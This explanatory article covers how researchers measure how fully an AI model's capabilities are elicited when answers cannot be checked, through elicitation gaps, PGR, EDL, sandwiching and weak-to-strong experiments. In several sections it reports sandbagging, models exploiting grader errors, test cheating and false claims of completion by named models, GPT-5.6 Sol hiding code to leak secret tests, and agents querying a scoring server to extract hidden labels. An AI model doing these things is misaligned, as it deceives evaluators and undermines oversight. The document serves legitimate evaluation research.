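# Measuring How Fully an AI Model's Capabilities Have Been Elicited When Answers Cannot Be Checked

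## The elicitation gap and what missing labels hide

Capability elicitation means drawing out what an AI model can already do. A large language model has many abilities after its initial training, but whether one of them shows up in an answer depends on the wording of the request, the tools available, the amount of computation the model may use and any further training for the task. Testers therefore observe only the model's performance under one set-up and have to judge how far that falls short of its ability. This is ordinary measurement when they know the right answers, but it is an unsolved problem when nobody can grade the work reliably, as with research strategy or long-range planning, so researchers have turned to indirect measures.

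Suppose an engineer asks a model to repair the same 100 faults in a software project under three set-ups. Each fault has a test that passes only if the repair works. With a plain prompt, the model repairs 30 (all scores here are illustrative). She then puts it inside a harness (the prompts, tools and control code a model works within) so that it can open files, run its code, read the error messages and try again. It now repairs 50. After she trains it on several thousand other repairs, it repairs 70.

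That last step, fine-tuning, is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. It adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, a person or program scores each one, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

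Write S(e) for the model's score under an elicitation e, and S\* for the best score that any elicitation could draw from it. The elicitation gap is then

gap(e) = S\* − S(e).

Nobody knows S\*, so testers substitute a ceiling, which is the best score reached with the strongest elicitation they tried. Since the ceiling cannot exceed S\* (sampling noise aside), the measured gap is a lower bound on the true gap. In the example, the plain prompt falls at least 40 points short of S\* and the harness at least 20. The measured gap for the fine-tuned model is zero, which means only that nothing else the engineer tried scored higher. METR (2024), an organisation that tests advanced models, warned that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tools might achieve.

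Gaps of this size do occur. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses (many papers call them "scaffolds") on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. One harness let the model alternate between reasoning and action, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a full plan before using any tool. At the harder of two levels, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst harness when runs affected by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 points when all runs were counted. The alternating harness also had a somewhat different set of tools, so harness structure may not explain the whole difference. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the difference was only about 6 points.

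Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but at the harder level, the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most from the structured harnesses. Better models will therefore not necessarily close the gap by themselves.

Scores can also depend on how much computation a model is allowed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models use ten to a thousand times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as published tests usually allow. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the usual cut-off, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. A tester who uses a small fixed budget may therefore underestimate the newest models most. For comparisons between models rather than whole agent systems, *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a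 Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that testers need to hold the harness fixed or match it across models.

### Three reasons for a poor answer

A poor answer has three possible explanations. The model may lack the ability. It may have the ability, but the prompt, harness or training failed to draw it out. Or it may have withheld what it could do.

Each calls for a different response. A model that lacks an ability has to learn it, while one with a dormant ability needs better elicitation. If a model is withholding an ability, a better prompt may achieve nothing. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists several kinds of underperformance that a tester would have to rule out. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, for instance to appear safer than it is. Another is an aversion to harmful tasks that persists even after training meant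 to remove refusals. A third is a failure of elicitation without any motive. A model that has learned to imitate people may answer as a person would, even when another approach would work better. METR adds that an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

The line between an absent ability and a dormant one is less firm than the engineer's example suggests. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that both can produce the same scores at first and both can improve with fine-tuning, but training has to supply more when the ability is absent. They give the question "What is 2 + 2?", where "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" may all be correct responses. A model that can produce all three only needs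 to learn which one the questioner wants, and a single example may be enough. More generally, if the model has m equally likely rules to choose from, its uncertainty is log₂ m bits, and one example that fits only one of the rules removes all of it. A model that has never learned to add would need more than that one example.

Donoway and colleagues turn this into a measure, excess description length (EDL). In simplified notation:

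EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L).

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i just before it trains on that example. The loss is measured in bits and is higher when the model gave the correct label a lower probability. L is the trained model's average loss on new examples. The sum estimates how much generally useful structure the model learned from the training data. If the labels are random, there is nothing general to learn and the sum is near zero. If training has to teach a skill with many parts, the amount learned per example rises for a while as the model covers more of them. If training only elicits a skill the model already has, a few examples can produce most of the improvement. These patterns come from deliberately simple models of learning, and the calculation needs a correct label at every step, so it can't be used on tasks without correct labels.

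Experiments also provide evidence of dormant ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of it. A hundred parameters seem too few to hold a new skill, so the original model probably already had most of the recovered ability.

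Still, several thousand worked repairs might teach the engineer's model something new as well as draw out what it knew, in which case 70 overstates what it could already do. A low score today also does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have sometimes drawn new abilities out of models long after their release.

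### The double loss

Everything so far has relied on ground-truth labels, which are reliable records of the right answer or of whether an output succeeded. In the repair task, a program produces these labels by running each test and recording a pass or a fail. The engineer subtracts one total from another to get the gap. The same results can also help close the gap by serving as rewards in reinforcement learning.

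Now suppose a laboratory asks the same model for a memo on which of four lines of safety research to fund next year and which to drop. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists steering a body of research among its "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. No test can check the memo, so the laboratory has to rely on a grader, which is a person, model or program that scores outputs and may be wrong.

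Suppose the grader gives the plain-prompt memo 6 out of 10 and the harness memo 8. The strategy may have improved, or the harness may have presented the same bad plan in tidier prose, with more citations and a more confident tone. Without labels the laboratory cannot tell which happened, so it has no trustworthy figure for present performance. It also has no trustworthy figure for the ceiling, because the same grader scores the memo from the strongest set-up.

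Without labels, the laboratory also loses a reliable training signal. If it trains on the grader's scores, the model learns to earn high scores, even where the grader is wrong about what makes a good strategy. Redwood Research warns that when human graders cannot tell a weak effort from a strong one, training might teach models to exploit the graders' mistakes. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) cites work in which models imitated human errors or produced false claims that people would rate highly. The memo's score could therefore rise throughout training without its advice improving.

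Expert demonstrations do not make up for missing labels, because a model that imitates experts is limited to what they can do and how they do it. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as the human participants. A model that copied the humans might do worse.

Missing labels also weaken methods that involve no training. One standard technique is to generate several answers and keep the best, which assumes that someone can recognise it. Another is to let the model resubmit until it succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues compared runs in which the model was told whether each submission was correct with runs in which it was told only that its answer had been saved. The correctness feedback mattered most on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. This feedback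 is itself a label, so it is unavailable for tasks such as writing strategy memos.

A weak result is ambiguous for the same reason. McFadyen and colleagues note that when extra computation does not help, the model may have reached a real limit or the set-up may have failed to elicit more. The engineer can try another harness on either task, but while she can count the passes on the repair task, she has to rely on the same questionable grader for the memo.

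Tests help expose deception in coding, though they don't prevent it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports on coding tasks designed to be impossible. In those reports, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. Researchers could count these cases because any claim of success had to be false, but nobody has a set of strategy questions with that property.

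Researchers have two broad ideas for training a model without reliable labels on the hard tasks. Easy-to-hard generalization trains the model on easy tasks with labels, in the hope that it also improves on the hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no external labels and looks for answers that are consistent with one another. Both methods face the measurement problem again when someone has to check whether they worked because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can directly measure generalization to a task without a way to evaluate performance on it.

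Most studies therefore replace the target task, which people care about but have no labels for, with a proxy task that testers can grade. Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which the target is designing an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, and the proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, a model can become excellent at the proxy and learn little about the target, even though the two tasks sound similar.

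### Why an answer cannot be checked

Labels go missing for different reasons, and the reason determines what a tester can do about it.

Some tasks can be checked, but only with a lot of work. ACM Queue gives the example of a book summary: gibberish is easy to spot, but to judge a coherent summary a reviewer may have to read the book. Long proofs and large bodies of code can take similar effort. A tester can often get labels for a few of these tasks. Redwood Research observes that a person could spend a week evaluating an action that an AI agent produced in five minutes. Spending that extra time somewhat extends what people can judge, but it isn't practical for thousands of actions.

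Other answers can be checked only later. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, mentions advice on experimental design in its research agenda *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, where feedback arrives only after someone has run the experiment. A test that uses such questions is a temporary evaluation, meaning that its labels are missing only for a time. The term also covers a test whose organisers know the answers but withhold them from the elicitation method. It is not an established term in the field.

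The hardest tasks are those on which experts would still disagree after they had time, money and all the available evidence. The funding memo is one of them. The laboratory will see the results of the research it funded but never what the rejected lines would have produced, and two good researchers may interpret the same results in opposite ways. Even when experts agree, their label can be wrong. A panel of experts in 1880 would have confidently endorsed the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it.

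Real work mixes the three. The memo cites papers that a patient reader could check this week, predicts results that will arrive next year, and rests on a judgement about what matters that may never be settled. Even where expert labels exist, they are not always reliable. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes building a benchmark for AI fact-checkers as at least as hard as building the fact-checker. It concludes that for complex work such as AI-written research reports, the labels themselves need to be audited continually.

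### Who needs the measurement

Risk assessors need to measure the elicitation gap because they must not underestimate a model. Redwood Research describes a capability evaluation as a procedure for finding an upper bound. The developer picks a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code in a month, then builds a proxy task, elicits the strongest performance possible and extrapolates to real use. If elicitation was weak, the bound is too low and the assurance is false. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. An assessor who missed an improvement of that size would greatly underestimate what skilled users could get the model to do.

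The other group wants a model's best work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a future in which people hand AI systems most of the work of making their successors safe, including strategic decisions. That work is open-ended and conceptually difficult, and humans could not check it effectively. Weak elicitation would waste ability that safety researchers badly need. An overestimate could be worse, because people would rely on work that only looks good. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that even AI systems that are not trying to sabotage anything could produce compelling but badly misleading safety assessments.

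Risk assessors can build some of their proxies around visible events, such as whether a backdoor works. People who want good research strategy from a model have far fewer such events to work with, and they need proxies the most.

### Five substitutes for missing labels

Researchers can take tasks whose answers they know, hide those answers from the elicitation method, and use them only to score the result. They can also pose questions that nobody can answer yet and score the responses once the outcomes are known. For hard tasks where success eventually becomes visible, they can score what an output achieved rather than how good it looked to a grader. They can have an adversary look for errors in answers or show that a grader is easy to fool. This approach becomes more important if humans find it increasingly hard to supply correct answers or judge complex solutions, as Marro, Yu and colleagues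 (2026) expect in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. Researchers can also estimate accuracy from patterns that need no labels on the target tasks, such as agreement between models, consistency among one model's answers, or the way performance changes with model size.

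## Measuring the gap when answers can be checked

A tester with reliable labels can measure the elicitation gap directly. She first scores the model with a baseline method, such as a plain prompt. Then she puts increasing effort into elicitation through better prompts, better tools, more computation and further training, and plots the model's score after each step against the effort. If the curve flattens, she takes the plateau as the ceiling, and the measured gap is the ceiling minus the baseline score.

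She tries out her improvements on a development set of tasks and reports scores from a separate test set. Otherwise she might tune a harness to the quirks of particular tasks and mistake the gain for ability.

METR (2024) traced a curve of this kind on 195 tasks, which included programming, repairing servers and answering science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 with only its initial training completed about 5% of the tasks in a simple harness that let it run commands. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, completed about 30% in the same harness. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a reward model, a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions. At each step, GPT-4 proposed eight actions and the reward model picked one. The score rose to 38%, but this 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

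The curve had apparently begun to flatten. METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to make a competently trained model much more capable, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. It had used only OpenAI's fine-tuning service and had not tried some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations. More elaborate harnesses did not always help. Two publicly available ones did noticeably worse than METR's simplest harness with the same model, so a tester should take the best score on the curve, even if it is not the last.

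A plateau also applies only to the kind of effort that was varied. METR's agents stopped improving before they had used 500,000 tokens per task, but they might have improved further with better tools. A plateau for one model doesn't carry over to the next either. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models kept improving at much larger budgets than testers usually allow.

### The share of the gap that a method closes

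Researchers often want to know how much of the gap a particular elicitation method closes. They calculate the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

Suppose a model answers 52% of questions correctly with a plain prompt, 64% with a new method and 76% with the strongest elicitation anyone has tried. The method gains 12 of the 24 available points, so its PGR is 50%. If the best possible elicitation would in fact reach 88%, there were 36 points to gain and the method closed only 33% of the gap. In general,

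true share = PGR × (ceiling − baseline) / (S\* − baseline),

where S\* is again the unknown maximum. Because the measured ceiling may fall short of it, PGR tends to flatter the method, and it flatters it most when the tester has made little effort to find a high ceiling.

In METR's figures, the raw model scored 5%, OpenAI's trained version 30% and METR's best agent 38%, so OpenAI's further training recovered about 76% of the measured gap. If better elicitation could have reached 60%, the share would have been 45%.

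A weak baseline also distorts the ratio. If the tester in the example had written a careless prompt that scored 40%, the same method would have had a PGR of 67%. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw GPT-4, and it notes that more work on them would probably have narrowed the gap it measured. PGR also becomes unstable when the baseline and ceiling are close together. If they are 74% and 76%, a change of one percentage point in the method's score changes its PGR by 50 points, and one point is well within sampling error on a few hundred questions.

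PGR is more reliable for ranking methods than for judging how much ability remains untapped. If two methods are tested on the same task with the same baseline, a higher ceiling shrinks both PGRs by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. Researchers use the same ratio in weak-to-strong experiments, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

### Deciding when to stop

A flat curve may only mean that the tester has run out of ideas. In guidelines that it wrote in 2024, METR asked testers to read the failed runs and sort the failures by cause:

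- "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works almost everywhere. The harness may cut off the task instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit its answer unchecked with most of its budget left.
- "Real" failures have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, for example.
- "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but if it checks less it may make more mistakes elsewhere.

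Testers were to keep working on the development set until they had dealt with every spurious failure and all the other major causes of failure, or at least the top five of those causes if new ones kept appearing. On the test set, they would still correct spurious failures, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success, but real failures stayed in the score. Testers could either patch tradeoffs on both sets or attempt a general fix on the development set alone.

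The guidelines also listed signs of problems with the testing. Low scores on easy tasks might point to poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set might mean the testers had overfitted their harness. At the end, the testers would declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. They did not have to rule out that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that worked.

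They would also declare that their safety margin was large enough. The margin covers elicitation that the testers have not done but that someone else may do later. METR had in mind improvements made by the developer before the next evaluation, or by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they stole the model's parameters. For example, if a developer considers a model dangerous at a score of 45, a measured score of 40 looks safe, but adding a margin of 10 points for later improvements raises it to 50, which is above the threshold.

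The margin is hard to choose. METR's own gain of 8 points is a rough guide, but its tasks were not specifically dangerous, and it suspected that developers had done less to train models for dangerous work, which would leave more room for easy gains. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Eli and Joel, describes another approach, which converts each gain into the multiple of training computation that would produce the same improvement. They warn that their write-up contains a lot of guesswork.

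METR was similarly frank about its guidelines, calling them "informed and reasoned guesses only", and had not yet run a full evaluation using them. It suggested checking the testers' declarations afterwards by asking another team to try to beat their score.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the organisation's default harnesses with the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. One of METR's harnesses, ReAct, alternates between taking an action and reading the result, while another, Triframe, consults an advisor model before each action. Neither company's harness appeared to outperform METR's defaults with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. A tester who uses METR's harnesses therefore probably isn't missing an easy gain from these two alternatives, though the comparison covers only two models and does not include further training.

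Developers can also give outside testers more access and guidance. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a version labelled "railfree", access to the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness for outside assessors. METR's post gives confidence intervals for its results but no separate margin for elicitation methods it did not try. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

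### What published papers report

Most academic papers give readers too little information to judge elicitation. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records and identified 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They used another language model to extract the details from each paper, then measured how far the tested model was behind the best one publicly available at the time. They measured this gap on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150.

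The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best available, which is roughly 30% more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Its size depends heavily on assumed test dates, because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year lowered the median to 3.8 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.8. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable model score, the median gap was 3.5 points.

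Their figures on settings bear more directly on elicitation. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Of the papers that tested such models, only 2.2% mentioned in the abstract whether the mode was on, and 21.2% did so in the full text. Only 5.6% of full-text papers on models capable of using tools disclosed whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. Meanwhile, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

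These figures do not measure how much better the models would have done with stronger elicitation, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests. A paper that does not mention tools may still have used them. Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference.

They illustrate the possible effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, where nine successive downgrades lower the score from 80.8% to about 9.9%. They estimated six of the nine steps from other comparisons, and the three they measured on the benchmark itself also switch to a different model, so the drop is not an elicitation gap.

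### Whether training reaches the ceiling

Fine-tuning is often the strongest elicitation available, so the ceiling tends to come from a fine-tuned model. Redwood Research examines when the score of such a model really bounds what the original could do. It works mainly through the case of deliberate underperformance but extends the argument to other causes. The argument has three premises:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
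2. Underperformance in training earns the model a lower reward or a higher loss.
3. Where training penalises underperformance in this way, it also removes it.

If all three hold, the trained model should score close to its best. Training may work quickly, because a habit such as refusing is simple and a few examples are usually enough to remove it. More generally, if little information separates the situations where a model does badly from those where it does well, a small amount of training may close the gap.

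But each premise can fail. With few tasks, the training set may not contain the weakness. Redwood Research imagines ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, where the model underperforms on only one. If that task falls in the test set, training does not address the underperformance. Testers sometimes make the two sets different on purpose so that the model cannot learn the test skill during training, but this makes the weakness more likely to appear only in the test.

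Training may not penalise underperformance when the demonstrations are weak. Suppose an expert finds six of the ten errors in each program she reviews, and a tester trains a model to reproduce her reports. A model that could find nine would get a higher loss for listing the extra three, so training would teach it to list only six. Its score would then reflect the expert's ability more than its own.

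Even when human demonstrators are highly skilled, a model's best strategy may be unlike theirs. Redwood Research gives the example of hiding messages in ordinary text, which can be done in many ways. People may not be able to guess which ones a model is good at. Reinforcement learning can help because it rewards results rather than imitation, but the model has to try a good strategy before training can reinforce it. If it tries a strategy once in 100,000 attempts on average, it has only about a 10% chance of trying it at least once in 10,000 attempts.

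Training can also penalise a weakness without removing it, because learning is inefficient. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may be too few. If the model fails on only one task in a thousand, fixing that failure barely changes the average loss. Developers may also be unable to train some abilities directly. Redwood Research describes a possible future model that has learned to improve from experience over days and can then do so over a month, even though developers cannot reliably train it on tasks that long.

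Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question". Researchers can test an elicitation method by deliberately hiding a model's ability and measuring how much of it the method recovers. But they can only check recovery up to a level of performance that someone has already observed, so success would not rule out that the model could do better.

The premise about penalties is the obvious weak point on tasks without reliable labels. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* suggests a rough workaround. Developers already use reinforcement learning on many tasks they can check, so one could conservatively assume that better elicitation would bring the model to the same level on messier work. For instance, if a model completes 80% of checkable engineering tasks, one would assume that it could also complete 80% of comparable planning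 tasks. This estimates the ceiling, but someone still has to decide which tasks are comparable. The size of the gap also remains unknown, because this method doesn't give a reliable score for the model's present planning.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

A ceiling from a fine-tuned model can also overestimate what the model could do before training because the model, like the engineer's repair model, may have learned something new. The shape of the effort curve helps to distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching one.

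Donoway and colleagues measure the difference with excess description length (EDL), which adds up how far a model's loss on each training example exceeds its final loss. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 3 bits per example and finish at 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. The first model's loss falls to 1 bit after one example and to 0.5 bits after the second, so its EDL is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 1,250 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the model that learned faster probably had the ability already.

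*Bits That Count* reports this pattern in experiments on several model families and on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching did to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's maximum performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

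Another effort curve counts trained parameters instead of examples. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports the share of the gap recovered (PGR) along this curve. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relation between the number of trained parameters and PGR. This pattern held across model sizes and families, and also when the models used more computation to answer.

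A fast early gain can still be misleading, because the model may have learned to write "The answer is" before its answer while the skill itself develops slowly or not at all. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Averages can also hide a useful new skill. If a model learns a rule that saves 1 bit per example but applies to only 5% of the tasks, the average improvement is 0.05 bits. EDL also depends on the training procedure, so testers should keep the procedure the same when they compare results.

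The purpose of the test determines how much the distinction matters. Someone who wants to know what a model already knows should discount gains that took thousands of examples. A risk assessor is more interested in the resources someone else would need to obtain the ability. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to unlock a dormant ability, while teaching a new one is a higher and more predictable barrier.

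### When automatic scores leave the level unclear

All these measurements assume that a recorded success shows the ability the tester wants to measure. In June 2026, METR's attempt to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon tested that assumption. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any other public model it had evaluated in its ReAct harness. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that set out the expected answer. METR got very different results depending on how it scored these attempts:

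| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempts as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer, so a few different scores can change the estimate substantially.

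METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can change how often a model cheats. A new prompt might therefore raise or lower the measured horizon even if the model's ability to do the work honestly stayed the same.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

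## Hiding known labels to imitate tasks without them

In one kind of temporary evaluation, researchers take a task with known answers, such as 2,000 maths problems, and hide the answers. The method prompts or trains the model using only the problems. The researchers then score the model against the true answers, and train another copy on the true answers to get a ceiling. They can then calculate the method's PGR, the share of the gap it closed.

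The PGR measures how well the method did on those maths problems. To draw conclusions about work that nobody can grade, such as the memo on which safety research to fund, the researchers also have to argue that the maths problems resemble that work in the ways that matter.

### Three requirements that conflict

The alignment researcher Jan Leike (2023) wrote in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a good test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to judge without help, and be one that researchers can score. These requirements conflict because the scores usually come from people, so a real task that is too hard for people to judge normally has no ground truth.

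Leike's favourite way around this is to have a person or an AI system add a subtle flaw to a model's real answer to a real request. An evaluator then sees either the original or the altered version, chosen at random, and has to find the flaw if there is one. Some evaluators work alone and others have an AI assistant, so the difference in their success rates measures how much the assistant helps.

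A member of Leike's audience objected that evaluators might notice traces of the editing and miss the error. Leike agreed that removing such traces could be difficult. The labels are also only relative, because the researchers know that the damaged answer is worse than the original, but the original may have been bad too.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed another way around the conflict, known as sandwiching. It uses a model that is more capable than non-experts at a task but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts only score the result at the end. The task is therefore hard for the non-experts to judge, but it still has labels.

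*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with medical advice. A large language model has memorised more medical research than any one clinician, along with debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. People without medical training would try to get it to give only appropriate advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. They would adjust prompts or training until they were convinced they had succeeded. Clinicians would then compare this model with one prepared under their own supervision. If the non-experts' model did worse, the researchers would change the method and start again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, because no expert will be available to check the result on a real target task.

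Bowman and colleagues simplified the design for their own experiment. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many specialised subjects. The other used questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

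People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The experiment was small, with five participants per task and 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant per task who did far better unaided than the others (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Those two outperformed the model, so they were not the non-experts the design requires, but excluding them left only four people per task.

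The QuALITY task is also hard only because of the time limit. Anyone who reads English fluently could answer the questions in half an hour, which is not true of research strategy.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software. Non-experts describe the program they want, and a model builds it. The measure is how close they come to the result expert supervision would achieve. Expert review is still difficult, because reviewing a large codebase takes a lot of skill and a reviewer can easily mistake a coding fault for a misunderstood requirement.

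Sandwiching is also limited to tasks for which there are experts one can trust, as Leike noted. It can't be used directly on tasks where experts would disagree about the answer.

### Weak labels from a small model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the non-experts with a small model, which makes the experiment cheap and quick to repeat. They proceeded in three steps:

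1. They trained a small model on true labels and let it label new examples. These weak labels contained many errors.
2. They trained a large model on the weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on true labels to get the ceiling.

The baseline for PGR is the small model's score, so a large model that copied the small model's labels, errors included, would have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues hoped for a higher PGR because a large model may already have a good internal representation of the task, which the weak labels would only need to elicit.

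The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that had received only their initial training, and covered three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets on topics such as ethics and common sense. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. The third was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
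|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | An added "confidence loss", which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, and over 40% in some cases where teacher and student were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
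| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Further training on the conversations without the human preferences, which added roughly 10–20% |

The large models nearly always did better than their teachers, but no remedy worked on every task. The results were worst on reward modelling, which is the closest of the three tasks to how developers train chatbots.

The confidence loss rewards the large model for confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. It helped mainly by making the large model copy fewer of the errors in those labels. Burns and colleagues found that large models trained without this loss improved at first, then got worse as they fit the errors more closely.

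This decline makes it important to stop training at the right moment. On the language datasets, PGR was 10 percentage points higher when Burns and colleagues chose that moment using the true labels instead of the weak ones. They did not count this as a valid method, since the true labels were supposed to be hidden, but it shows how much a score can rise when the true labels influence even one decision.

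They also described two ways in which the experiment may be easier than the problem it imitates. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they could easily learn to reproduce human errors. The large models in the experiment had not had similar practice imitating small models, and larger ones copied their teachers' errors less. Second, the initial training data probably contained questions and answers much like those in the tests, and knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to elicit.

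### AI agents that optimise the measure

A program can calculate PGR on a hidden-label task, so AI agents can try to increase it by themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this job to nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The weak teacher and the student were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, respectively. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

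Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

The researchers had removed all the labels from the agents' working environment. The agents sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. They could do this as often as they liked, and this was enough to reveal labels. Suppose the test has n questions, each with two possible answers. Changing one prediction and leaving the rest alone moves the PGR by

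1 / (n × (ceiling − baseline)),

upwards if the new answer is right and downwards if it is wrong. With 1,000 questions and 20 percentage points between baseline and ceiling, the PGR moves by half a point, which is enough to tell the agent the correct answer. Some agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of. Limiting the number of submissions stopped such tricks only at very strict limits, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

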